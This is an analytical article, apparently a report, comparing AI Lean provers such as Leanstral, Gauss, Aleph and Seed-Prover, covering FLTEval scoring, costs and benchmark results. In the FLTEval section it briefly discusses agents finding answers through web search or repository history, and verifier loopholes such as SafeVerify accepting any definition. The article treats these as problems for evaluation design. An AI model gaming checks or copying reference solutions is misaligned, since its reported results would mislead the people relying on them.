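The maintainers wanted more than a correct proof, however. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the project was meant to improve understanding of the proof and build a library for later work. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss repeated local arguments where a person would write a reusable lemma. It proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 separately, while some other proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Shortening the 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than producing them, and the maintainers were still revising the code in April. The five days therefore understate the work required for a project that other people will extend.

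Math, Inc. has published little about how Gauss searches or which models it uses. In March 2026 outsiders could register for early access or use the company's *Open Gauss*, a public program that coordinates several agents in a Lean project. Open Gauss is not enough to reproduce the sphere-packing run.

By December 2026, 200,000 lines was no longer exceptional, as Anthropic's Fermat proof was 65 times as long. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose platform coordinated the agents, reports that the proof took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts had failed because agents lost track of the project and repeated each other's work.

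### Was Mistral's remark fair?

Mistral contrasted Leanstral with existing systems that either wrap a large general model or focus on single mathematical problems. The closed provers fit this description unevenly:

| System | Model trained for Lean | Main work by March 2026 | Outside use in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | yes | competition problems | no public route known |
| Aristotle | yes | competition problems, gaps in Lean projects | open registration, API |
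| Seed-Prover 1.5 | yes | competition and textbook problems | terms unknown |
| AxiomProver | unknown | competition problems, research conjectures | no public route known |
| Aleph | yes, apparently alongside other models | competition problems | not public in December 2025 |
| Gauss | unknown | formalization of long proofs | early access by registration |

AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 use models that their developers trained to prove theorems in Lean, so "wrapper" is the wrong word for them. It fits Numina-Lean-Agent much better, and perhaps part of Aleph. The remark's other half, about single problems, describes AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5 well, and also most of what Axiom had published.

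Aristotle is the clearest example of a closed prover that has its own trained model and can take a whole Lean project. The sphere-packing team received contributions made with it in autumn 2025, months before Leanstral existed. By spring 2026, Harmonic was advertising in *The AI agent that proves software correct* that Aristotle could edit files directly in a user's repository. Gauss also handles more than single problems, though it may be a wrapper around another model.

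Mistral's remark makes more sense as a description of its own priorities. Most of the closed systems put substantial resources into a few difficult targets. For a Putnam problem or a famous theorem, a developer can justify dozens of chip-days, or weeks of cleanup afterward. Someone whose proof has stopped compiling after a Lean update needs a small correction within minutes, and may need another the next day. Leanstral's 6.5 billion active parameters suit these repairs. Solving an olympiad problem doesn't show that a prover would make them well or cheaply.

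The same difference in aims limits what Leanstral can do without further training. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested how well systems translate theorems and proofs into Lean, including whether the translations keep the original meaning. Leanstral 1.5 succeeded on 15.7% of tasks, with four attempts at each. After Ganesh trained the model further and adapted its harness, the system reached 36.7% and outperformed Aristotle. An outside researcher could not have adapted Aristotle this way because Harmonic doesn't release its weights.

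## Mistral's own test: FLTEval scores and costs

Competition problems are a poor guide to ordinary repository work, so Mistral built its own benchmark, FLTEval, from the history of a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London. The project, which *FLT* (Buzzard and Taylor, 2025) describes as ongoing, aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. This project is separate from Anthropic's 13-million-line proof, which came out about six months after Leanstral and covers the whole theorem.

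### How a pull request becomes a task

Programmers contribute to a shared project through pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that the maintainers review before accepting. A pull request to the FLT project might change more than one file to introduce a mathematical concept, prove several lemmas about it and use them in a theorem. The repository had 744 pull requests, according to an index of scientific software.

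For each pull request in FLTEval, the model has to complete all the proofs and correctly define the new concepts. This is a broader task than a competition problem, where someone has already written the definitions and the statement. Mistral did not say in either of its announcements how many tasks there are or whether a model earns credit for finishing part of a pull request.

Partial credit could change the scores a lot. Suppose a pull request contains ten lemmas, and a model proves each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It proves nine lemmas on average, but the chance that it proves all ten is only

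$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

On a benchmark of such tasks, the same model would score about 35 under an all-or-nothing rule and 90 if each lemma counted separately.

*SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs in public Lean projects, takes 21 of its test items from the same FLT repository. Each item is a single `sorry`, so the model gets the statement and the definitions. The other items come from many repositories, including a project on the prime number theorem and one that verifies cryptographic code. FLTEval's tasks are larger, but they all come from one project with its own conventions and area of mathematics, so a model that does well on them may do worse elsewhere.

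### Scoring a new definition

Lean can check the proofs in a pull request, but it can't tell whether a definition captures the intended concept. Suppose the new concept is that of an even number, and three models define it in different ways:

```lean
def IsEvenA (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def IsEvenB (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0
def IsEvenC (n : Nat) : Prop := True
```

All three compile and have the same type. The first two are equivalent, while the third makes every number even. If the original pull request used the first version, a scorer that compared text would wrongly reject the second. Theorems about the concept help catch the faulty definition only if they can't be proved with it. A model using that definition can easily prove that 4 is even, or that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it can't prove that 3 is not even.

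A strict scorer could require a proof that the model's definition is equivalent to the original. This would accept the second version and reject the third, but such a proof may be hard to find for the complicated structures in the FLT project. A scorer could also test whether later theorems from the project still hold, or leave the decision to a person or another language model. Mistral doesn't explain in its announcements which method FLTEval uses.

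SafeVerify, which Mistral used in training, couldn't be used to make this judgement. It accepts any body of the right type for an unfinished definition, so all three versions above would pass. If a completed definition uses an unfinished one, SafeVerify also treats the completed one as unfinished, so the submission can change either body.

### The March results

Mistral AI compared Leanstral with three Claude models from Anthropic and three open-weight models from Chinese companies:

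| Model | Attempts | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Leanstral | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral | 4 | $72 | 29.3 |
| Leanstral | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | not given | 25.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | not given | not given | about 20.1 |
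| GLM5 | not given | not given | about 16.6 |

With one attempt each, Leanstral, Haiku and Sonnet are within two points of one another, which is probably too close to rank them. If a benchmark has N tasks and a model solves a share p of them, the standard error of the score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is roughly

$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

points. For Leanstral's 21.9, that is about 4.1 points with 100 tasks. Even if all 744 pull requests had become tasks, it would be 1.5. Opus's lead of 17.7 points over one Leanstral attempt is much too large to be chance, unless the benchmark is very small.

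Mistral preferred to compare Leanstral with Sonnet. Two Leanstral attempts beat Sonnet by 2.6 points at about a fifteenth of the cost. Haiku is a harder comparison, since it scored almost as high as Sonnet at a third of the cost. Eight Leanstral attempts still scored eight points more than Haiku and, at $145, cost less than one Haiku run.

Among the open models, Leanstral beat GLM5 and Kimi-K2.5 with a single attempt. Mistral describes those two models' scores as the level at which they stopped improving. When comparing Leanstral with Qwen3.5, Mistral treated equal numbers of attempts as equal cost. This may understate Leanstral's advantage, because Qwen3.5 needs about 2.6 times as much computation per token, but comparing total costs would also require token counts.

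### What extra attempts add

Mistral wrote that Leanstral "continues to scale linearly" as it went from two attempts to four. The full set of scores doesn't fit that description:

| Attempts | Score | Gain from doubling | Extra cost per extra point | Score if every task had a 21.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | | | 21.9 |
| 2 | 26.3 | 4.4 | $4 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 3.0 | $12 | 62.8 |
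| 8 | 31.0 | 1.7 | $43 | 86.2 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 0.9 | $161 | 98.1 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and the last two gains were each a little over half the previous one. If every doubling had added 4.4 points, as the first did, sixteen attempts would have scored 39.5, almost exactly level with Opus. If gains kept halving beyond sixteen attempts, all further doublings together would add only about 0.9 points, leaving the March model just under 33. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that no affordable number of attempts would have brought the model up to Opus's score.

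The last column shows the expected score if all tasks were equally difficult and attempts were independent. Two attempts would then both fail with probability 0.781², so the model would solve 39% of the tasks. Its actual score was 26.3, which means the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this model.

If each task counts as simply solved or unsolved, the first two scores are enough to estimate how greatly. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a particular task. Two attempts solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². The average of p over all tasks is 0.219 and the average of 2p − p² is 0.263, so

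$$\text{average of } p^2 = 2 \times 0.219 - 0.263 = 0.175.$$

Since p² is the chance that both attempts succeed, a second attempt succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where the first one did (0.175/0.219), but on only about 6% of the tasks where the first one failed (0.044/0.781). Leanstral therefore solved roughly a fifth of the benchmark fairly reliably and rarely solved the rest.

The sixteen-attempt score supports the same conclusion. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would solve that task at least once in sixteen attempts about 81% of the time. Yet 68% of the tasks remained unsolved, so most of these must have been nearly beyond the model's ability. Users whose first two or three attempts fail would probably do better to split the task, give the model a hint or switch to a stronger model than to pay for more attempts.

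### Where the 92-fold gap comes from

Mistral's statement that Opus costs 92 times as much as Leanstral compares $1,650 with $18, the price of one attempt. At that price Leanstral scored 17.7 points less. With sixteen attempts the gap in cost shrinks to

$$\frac{1650}{290} \approx 5.7$$

and Leanstral is still 7.7 points behind. Both ratios are correct, but a buyer who wants Leanstral's best score should use the second.

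The 92-fold difference in cost does not account for Opus's higher score. If the score is the percentage of tasks solved, dividing each model's cost by its score shows that Opus costs about 51 times as much per solved task as Leanstral with one attempt, and 4.6 times as much as Leanstral with sixteen. The additional tasks that Opus solves are presumably harder, so they may be worth more to the user.

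The models could also be combined by running Leanstral twice on every task, for $36, and passing the 73.7% it fails to Opus. If those tasks cost Opus about as much as the average task, the second stage would cost around $1,216, bringing the total to about $1,250, compared with $1,650 for Opus alone. The combined score should be at least as high as Opus's own. The saving would probably be smaller than this 24%, because the tasks that Leanstral fails are likely to take Opus longer too.

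All of the Leanstral costs rest on an assumed price. The cost of running an agent depends on how many tokens it reads and writes and the price of each kind, and Mistral's announcement gives neither the token counts nor the prices. The endpoint was free or nearly free, and Mistral AI's documentation later listed version 1.5 at $0. So $18 is an estimate of what a run would cost at some commercial rate. Nobody outside Mistral can tell how much of the cost gap comes from a low rate and how much from short attempts, including any in which the model gave up early.

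### Several attempts against one

Comparing sixteen attempts by one model with a single attempt by another can be fair when the measure is total cost, since Lean identifies any successful proof. The table shows the score each model achieved for the money spent, but not which model is better with the same number of attempts, because Mistral gave no score for two or more Opus attempts.

FLTEval's pass@k scores overstate what a user gets automatically from repeated attempts at tasks that include new definitions. FLTEval can compare each attempt with a pull request that mathematicians have already written, but a user working on something new has no such reference. If sixteen attempts produce five different definitions that all compile, Lean can't determine which one is right, so a person has to read all five.

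If FLTEval has an all-or-nothing rule, that rule would have the opposite effect. Two attempts that each completed a different half of the same pull request would both fail. A user could often combine them, because a lemma that Lean accepts in one attempt also holds in the other if the definitions match.

### Mistral's harness and a public answer key

Mistral ran every model in Vibe, which it did not modify for the evaluation. Using one harness makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models. But Mistral designed Leanstral to run in Vibe, while Anthropic's models usually do such work in Claude Code. The choice of harness can matter a great deal, as Zhou's comparison of Maestro with Claude Code showed, so the Claude models might have scored higher in a harness built for them or for Lean. The scores still show what a Vibe user could expect from each model, which is a reasonable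 thing to measure.

A more serious problem is that the answers to the tasks are public. Once the FLT maintainers accept a pull request, anyone can read its definitions and proofs online, and companies may include them in training data. Mistral had a particular reason to train on repositories of this kind. It said the Lean release in its March repair example was too recent for the model to have seen, but it gave no such assurance about FLTEval in either announcement. The Claude models may have seen the same code, so it isn't clear which models benefit most.

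An agent can also find an answer while it works, for example by searching the web or looking through later versions in the repository's history. Lwin warns that a successful Lean check doesn't show that an agent avoided reference solutions, and that leaked information and infrastructure errors can invalidate overall scores. For instance, a faulty test setup could stop Lean before it finishes checking a slow but correct proof. Lwin's protocol runs the agent in an isolated sandbox and checks that the proof submitted for review is the one the agent produced. In March, outsiders couldn't look for such problems in FLTEval because Mistral had promised to release it but hadn't yet done so.

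Completing a task also doesn't mean that maintainers would accept the code, as the long cleanup of Gauss's sphere-packing code showed. Mistral's description covers proofs and correct definitions, but not whether the code is general, readable or easy to build on. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points to the same limitation in Anthropic's Fermat proof, whose repository is an unmaintained research artifact that accepts no contributions. The Poincaré project required new code for large parts of geometry, and although the proof is complete, its developers still plan to remove duplication and generalize definitions. FLTEval is based on a project that accepts contributions, so it is more realistic than a set of isolated theorems. It would be closer to a maintainer's work if its scorer rejected correct but clumsy code.

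### The scores of Leanstral 1.5

Mistral AI released the whole benchmark in July, together with much better scores for Leanstral 1.5:

| | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral (March table) | 21.9 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.6 | not given |

The July announcement gives 31.9 as the earlier model's score with eight attempts, but the March table has 31.0 for eight and 31.9 for sixteen. Someone may have copied the wrong row, although a rerun could also explain the difference. If it is a mistake, it understates Mistral's improvement, which would be 12.2 points rather than 11.3.

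Going from one attempt to eight adds 14.3 points to the new model's score, compared with 9.1 for the March model. The new model has more tasks that it can solve on some attempts but not reliably. Many others are still beyond it. If all tasks were equally hard, eight independent attempts with a 28.9% chance each would score about 93, but the model scores 43.2.

With eight attempts, version 1.5 beats Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points, and Mistral puts the cost at one-seventh of Opus's. If Opus still cost $1,650, version 1.5 cost about $236, or $29 per attempt, compared with $18 for the March model. Either each attempt used more tokens or Mistral assumed a higher price. The new version is still good value, since one attempt scores nearly as much as four attempts by the March model, which cost $72.

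With one attempt each, Opus still leads by 10.7 points. It would also retake the lead if a second attempt added 3.7 points to its score, less than the 4.4 that the March Leanstral gained from its second. However, two Opus runs would cost $3,300, about fourteen times as much as eight attempts by Leanstral 1.5. The July result is therefore an advantage for users with a fixed budget, but it doesn't make Leanstral 1.5 the stronger model.

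Opus 4.6 is also an outdated baseline. By October, researchers were testing provers with Claude Opus 5. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* had reported that Claude wrote the company's Fermat proof largely on its own. That project used many coordinated agents, so its result can't be converted into an FLTEval score, but it leaves little doubt that general models have improved at this kind of mathematics since Mistral's March table. The published proof could also contaminate later FLTEval results, because new models may have learned from it.

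Every FLTEval score here comes from Mistral. Other groups have been able to run the benchmark since July, but Mistral has closed the endpoints for both versions of Leanstral, so repeating the March results requires the downloaded weights and enough hardware to serve them. In the model card, Mistral advises people to use its own service if the model performs poorly on a local server, but this is no longer possible through either endpoint. The recommended temperature of 1.0 also makes the model's output vary from run to run. A lower score in an outside test could therefore come from the server setup or from chance, and telling which would take several full passes through the benchmark.

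## Leanstral and other provers on shared benchmarks

The first Leanstral can't be ranked against rival provers from the scores published in March 2026, because Mistral reported only FLTEval results and its rivals mostly reported results on competition problems. Other developers couldn't run FLTEval until Mistral released it in July. The technical report that Mistral promised in March might have included competition scores, but Mistral didn't mention the report in its July announcement.

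That announcement did include scores for Leanstral 1.5 on benchmarks that other provers also use, so any comparison on those benchmarks is with the newer model.

### Problems from school to doctoral level

The test set of miniF2F consists of 244 problems from high-school competitions, some of them from the IMO.

PutnamBench contains undergraduate competition problems. *PutnamBench* (2024) introduced it with 640 problems translated by hand into formal languages, and it now has 672. Most Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, as the benchmark's developers explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, and the public leaderboard has separate tracks with and without the answer. In the 2025 problem about matrices in a circle, for instance, the smallest possible size is 3, and a prover that isn't given this number has to find it as well as prove it is right. Mistral doesn't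 say whether the version it used included the answers.

FATE-H and FATE-X each have 100 abstract algebra problems. FATE-H problems are at the level of honours or graduate exams, and FATE-X problems are at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. *FATE* (2025) requires submissions to keep all the original definitions and lemma statements in their original order.

### The July scores

Mistral AI reported that Leanstral 1.5 solved all of miniF2F, 587 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, 87% of FATE-H and 34% of FATE-X.

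A high miniF2F score no longer sets a prover apart. The first version of Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems in 2025. A month before Mistral's announcement, *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported solving 242 with a single attempt per problem, and the remaining two with extra attempts and informal proofs as hints.

FATE is more informative because earlier open models had failed almost completely on it. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at 3% on FATE-H and 0% on FATE-X, even with 64 attempts. Its own system, AxProverBase, a deliberately simple harness around Claude Opus 4.5, reached 66% on FATE-H and 24% on FATE-X. Seed-Prover 1.5 had 80% and 33%.

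Mistral calls Leanstral's two FATE scores a new state of the art. Leanstral clearly leads Seed-Prover on FATE-H but is ahead by only one problem on FATE-X. Mistral's comparison also omits *M2F* (2026), a system for translating textbooks into Lean whose developers had tested it on FATE-H in February.

### How the score grows with the token budget

For PutnamBench, Mistral gave the model eight attempts per problem and varied the number of tokens that each attempt could use:

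| Tokens per attempt | Solved | Share | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 6.5% | 628 |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36.3% | 428 |
| 1 million | 493 | 73.4% | 179 |
| 4 million | 587 | 87.4% | 85 |

An attempt longer than 200,000 tokens, the recommended context limit, has to continue through compactions. Raising the token budget beyond that point added 343 of the 587 problems solved, more than half of the final score. Training on tasks that span several compactions therefore seems to have helped in competition mathematics as well as in the AVL-tree proof.

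The number of newly solved problems per doubling of the budget falls from about 107 between 200,000 and 1 million tokens to 47 between 1 million and 4 million. But there are also fewer problems left to solve. From 200,000 tokens upward, each doubling removes about 31% of the problems that are still unsolved, which fits the formula

$$U(B) \approx 85 \left(\frac{B}{4{,}000{,}000}\right)^{-0.54}$$

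where B is the budget per attempt and U is the number of unsolved problems. The formula gives 180 for 1 million tokens and 429 for 200,000, almost exactly the measured values. It fails at 50,000, where it predicts more unsolved problems than the benchmark contains.

If the pattern continued, 8 million tokens per attempt would bring the total to roughly 613. Getting down to three unsolved problems would take about 2 billion tokens per attempt, nearly 500 times Mistral's largest budget. This extrapolates from only three points, but it suggests that Leanstral 1.5 could still improve with a moderately larger budget and that adding tokens alone would be a very inefficient way to finish the benchmark.

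Extra computation helped much more here than it did for the March model on FLTEval, where making sixteen attempts instead of one raised the score by ten points. However, the two results measure different things, because a model can build on its failures within one long attempt but not across separate attempts.

### The comparison with other provers

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H / FATE-X | Conditions on PutnamBench | Cost per problem |
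|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | 587 of 672 (87.4%) | 87% / 34% | eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens | about $4 (Mistral's estimate) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) | 580 of 660 (87.9%) | 80% / 33% | budget of 10 H20-days per problem | $300 or more (Mistral's estimate) |
| Aleph (January 2026) | 668 of 672 (99.4%) | – | English statement supplied; up to three runs with rising limits | $68 per solved problem |
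| Aleph (August 2026) | 672 of 672 (100%) | – | the same, plus a final run | $74 per solved problem |
| Goedel-Architect (June 2026) | 508 of 672 (75.6%) | – | one plan, revised up to 16 times | $0.44 |
| Goedel-Architect with hints | 597 of 672 (88.8%) | – | four attempts, informal proofs written by AI | $1.65 per solved problem |
| AxProverBase (February 2026) | 54.7% | 66% / 24% | one run of up to 50 revisions, with web search | $12.60, averaged over several benchmarks |

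Mistral wrote that Leanstral 1.5 solved seven more problems than Seed-Prover 1.5, but the two totals come from different versions of the benchmark, and Seed-Prover's percentage is slightly higher. ByteDance used 660 problems from the years up to 2024. The twelve added since are presumably from the 2025 competition, and Seed-Prover solved eleven of that competition's problems in a separate run with a larger budget. Adding those eleven would give it 591 of 672, four more than Leanstral.

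Errors in the benchmark also create doubt. Logical Intelligence says that by August, Aleph had helped correct 28 faulty formal statements, up from 15. A prover tested before those corrections may have lost points on statements that nobody could prove. Since 28 problems are four times Mistral's margin, it is fairest to treat Leanstral 1.5 and Seed-Prover 1.5 as level on PutnamBench.

### What an attempt includes

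Ranking these systems by their number of attempts would make little sense, because a single attempt can include many revisions. Goedel-Architect's score of 508 counts as pass@1, but the system writes a plan of definitions and lemmas, tries to prove the lemmas in parallel and revises the plan up to sixteen times. It solved only 200 problems with its original plans alone. AxProverBase revises a proof up to 50 times in its single run. Aleph's successful proofs in the August figures took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean.

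Tokens allow a better comparison, at least for some of them. AxProverBase used about 4.2 million tokens per PutnamBench problem. ByteDance also tested its Lean prover without the informal prover and the sketching model. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, this setup solved 359 of 660 problems, or 54%. It allowed up to 64 runs of 64,000 tokens, for a maximum of

$$64 \times 64{,}000 \approx 4.1 \text{ million tokens.}$$

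Leanstral would have the same token total if each of its eight attempts could use 512,000 tokens. By the formula above, it would then solve about 414 problems, or 62%. It would still lead AxProverBase, but by about 7 points instead of the 33 in the table. Much of Leanstral's final score thus comes from a larger token allowance, which Mistral can afford because each token is cheap. The comparison is approximate because AxProverBase's figure is actual use, while the other two are upper limits.

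### Four dollars and three hundred

Mistral doesn't explain how it arrived at $4. The figure could cover one attempt or all eight, and it could be an average over all problems or only the solved ones. If it covers a single attempt, eight would cost up to $32, still less than half of Aleph's average.

On the lower reading, $4 for each of the 672 problems, the whole run would cost $2,688. If every attempt at the 85 unsolved problems used its full token budget, those attempts alone would take 2.72 billion tokens, so the average price could be at most about $1 per million tokens. That is plausible for a model with 6.5 billion active parameters, particularly because an agent rereads much of its context and providers often charge less for repeated text. Both endpoints are now closed, so a user's cost depends on their own hardware.

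The figure for Seed-Prover is even less certain. Ten days on one H20 chip is 240 hours, so $300 implies a rental price of $1.25 per hour. ByteDance gives the ten days as a time budget, and Seed-Prover found most of its solutions within the first few hours. A typical solved problem may therefore have cost much less than $300.

Aleph's costs are Logical Intelligence's own figures, including the range of $54 to $68 that Mistral quotes. The company first set a limit of $100 per problem, then retried the failures with limits of $300 and $1,000. It reported 637 solved problems at an average of $54 in December 2025 and 668 at $68 in January. The last four, solved in August, added $4,336 to the total, or about $1,084 each, which the overall average of $74 obscures. Solving 90% of the benchmark would cost far less per problem than solving all of it.

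### Do hints disqualify a prover?

Mistral acknowledged that some provers ranked higher than Leanstral 1.5 but said they either received natural-language guidance or cost far more. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* simplified this, reporting that only Aleph beats it on PutnamBench and leaving out Goedel-Architect's score of 597 with hints.

Goedel-Architect's hints on PutnamBench were mostly informal proofs written by a separate process running on DeepSeek's open-weight models, rather than proofs copied from published solutions. The mathematics therefore came from another part of the same AI system, as in Numina-Lean-Agent and Seed-Prover 1.5. For four of the 2025 problems, the hints came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. A proof copied from a published solution would be a good reason to list a result separately, because the prover would only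 have to translate it. Leanstral also reasons in ordinary language before it writes Lean, but it has no separate component for this.

Cost doesn't distinguish the two either. The hinted run cost $986, or $1.47 for each of the 672 problems, which is less than Mistral's estimate for Leanstral. Hints raised the number of problems Goedel-Architect solved from 508 to 597, at a cost of at most about $11 for each extra problem. If Leanstral's $4 is an average over all problems, using it instead of Goedel-Architect without hints solves 79 more problems at about $30 each.

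Goedel-Architect therefore had the better result for a user who only wants cheap proofs of Putnam problems. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Leanstral has less than half as many total parameters, which matters to anyone storing and running the model. Leanstral's score also doesn't depend on a second model that is good at informal mathematics.

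### General models finish the benchmark

In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reported that its best simple setup for a general AI agent proved 213 PutnamBench problems, then enough for third place on the leaderboard. Less than a year later, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) described EasyProver, an Amazon harness around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general model. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in one run, without any additional training of the model. By October 2026, the top score on the public leaderboard was 100%, both with and without the answers supplied.

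Solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, so the model may have seen many of them in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean proofs are still valid, but the score may overstate how well the system handles new problems. EasyProver also proved all six of the much more recent 2026 IMO problems, though Ganguly and colleagues don't rule out that the model had seen solutions to those too.

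They did not test Fable 5 with access to Lean but without their harness, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 subagents. The PutnamBench result therefore doesn't show how much of it is due to the model, though a test with a much simpler harness gives some idea.

### Two tests run by outsiders

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) uses 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs the language models itself, with a Mathlib search tool, a tool that runs Lean code and at most 40 turns per problem. The models have no internet access and get each problem in both English and Lean. These were some of the results on 29 October 2026:

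| System | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
| Aleph | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | $5.23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 91% | $0.47 |
| Aristotle | 86% | not recorded |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 10% | $0.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9% | $1.30 |

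Fable 5, the model in EasyProver, proved 95% of these problems without an elaborate harness, and its successor proved them all. The problems differ from PutnamBench's, but the results are good evidence that recent general models can write difficult Lean proofs with only basic tools.

Leanstral is not among ProofBench's 54 entries. Mistral's two general models did badly, but they are a poor guide to how Leanstral would do, because Mistral trained Leanstral on Lean and has not announced any such specialization for the other two. The 40-turn limit could hurt Leanstral, which owes much of its PutnamBench score to very long attempts. A low ProofBench score also does not always reflect weak mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything, although nearly all the proofs it submitted were correct.

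Test conditions also differed between systems here. Aristotle and Aleph ran on their developers' own systems and could write separate lemmas, while the language models had to put everything into one proof. Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the problems because Vals AI could not turn this off. Aleph scored 99% with a $75 limit per problem, and reached 100% only after Logical Intelligence asked for a second run with a $500 limit. Vals AI also accepts proofs that use native evaluation, which strict checkers such as SafeVerify reject and which Trail of Bits used in a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This changed seven models' scores by one problem each, so it matters only for close rankings.

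Lean Eval, a leaderboard on Lean's website, is for harder problems. Most are known theorems that can be stated in Mathlib but aren't yet part of it. The organizers hoped that the general models available at launch would be unable to solve most of the problems. One of the theorems is that there are exactly 230 space groups, the possible symmetry types of a crystal. AxiomProver has proved it and leads the leaderboard with 264 solved problems.

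Lean Eval checks every solution with Comparator, so the proofs are reliable, but it is not a controlled comparison of provers because participants choose what to submit and how much to spend. Lwin describes an accepted submission of about 28,600 lines for which a person gave the agent strategic guidance and restored its work after technical failures. The problem selection also disadvantages Aristotle, because the organizers usually dropped any problem it could solve with a single request. Leanstral's position on this leaderboard, or its absence from it, would therefore be weak evidence of its ability.

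### The position of a small specialized model

In July, specialized training still seemed to make up for a model's smaller size. Leanstral 1.5 scored far higher on PutnamBench than AxProverBase with Opus 4.5, which costs much more to run, and it matched a closed prover that used days of chip time. By October, general models had removed most of that advantage. Users who can send a self-contained theorem to an outside company and want the highest chance of proving it now have little reason to choose Leanstral.

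Requena and colleagues had given reasons to expect this. They argued, as Liu and colleagues also had, that a harness improves with each better model. They added that a general model adapts more easily to new versions of Lean and Mathlib, while a specialized one may need more training. Mistral released only one update while Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

A small model isn't necessarily cheaper per proof. Sonnet 5.5 used about 420,000 tokens for the average ProofBench problem, whereas Leanstral could use up to 32 million on a single PutnamBench problem. The problems differ and the second number is a maximum, so the ratio between them would be misleading. But a low price per token may not offset a long search if a stronger model finds the proof quickly.

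Training on Lean may still be useful. Aleph, which has a perfect score on both PutnamBench and ProofBench, includes at least one specialized model. The best systems now score too close to the maximum on competition benchmarks for those benchmarks to distinguish between them. Leanstral 1.5 scored 87% on PutnamBench but only 43.2 on FLTEval with the same number of attempts. Proving an isolated theorem is now easier than working inside an existing project, and a specialized model could still be worth training if it were better at the latter.

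Leanstral could also gain from a better harness. Repeatedly revising the plan raised the number of problems DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved from 200 to 508 without changing the model, and the method is not specific to DeepSeek. Ganesh's gains with an adapted version also suggest that Leanstral can score higher than Mistral's own results.

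## AI systems that verify software

Provers trained on mathematics do much worse on programs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, tested four of them on 427 Lean tasks about code, and the best proved only 23.8%, even with 128 attempts per task. The researchers suggest that models have few examples to learn from, because textbooks and online discussions contain many mathematical arguments in ordinary language but few explanations of how to prove a program correct. They also suggest that provers struggle because programs define their own functions, for which Mathlib has no lemmas.

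Mistral AI wants people to use Leanstral for trustworthy code but describes version 1.5 as trained primarily for mathematics. Neither of the company's Leanstral announcements includes a score on a benchmark of verified programs. The evidence about Leanstral's performance on software is mainly demonstrations, such as an AVL-tree proof and a search for bugs in Rust code.

### Solvers and proof assistants

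There are two main ways to verify a program. In the first, the programmer adds annotations to the code and an automatic solver does the proving. Dafny, a language designed for verification, takes this approach, as does Verus, a tool for programs in Rust. Here is a Dafny method that finds the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
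  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the caller must guarantee, here that the array is not empty. The `ensures` line is a postcondition that the method guarantees in return, here that no element is larger than `m`. The two `invariant` lines are hints about the loop, and must be true before the first iteration and after each one.

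Dafny turns all this into logical formulas called verification conditions and passes them to a solver such as Z3. The second invariant produces three conditions. At the start, i is 1 and m equals a[0], so the invariant holds for the first element. If it holds for the first i elements, it must still hold for i + 1 elements after the loop compares a[i] with m. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the invariant covers every element and the postcondition follows. A solver can prove conditions this simple by itself.

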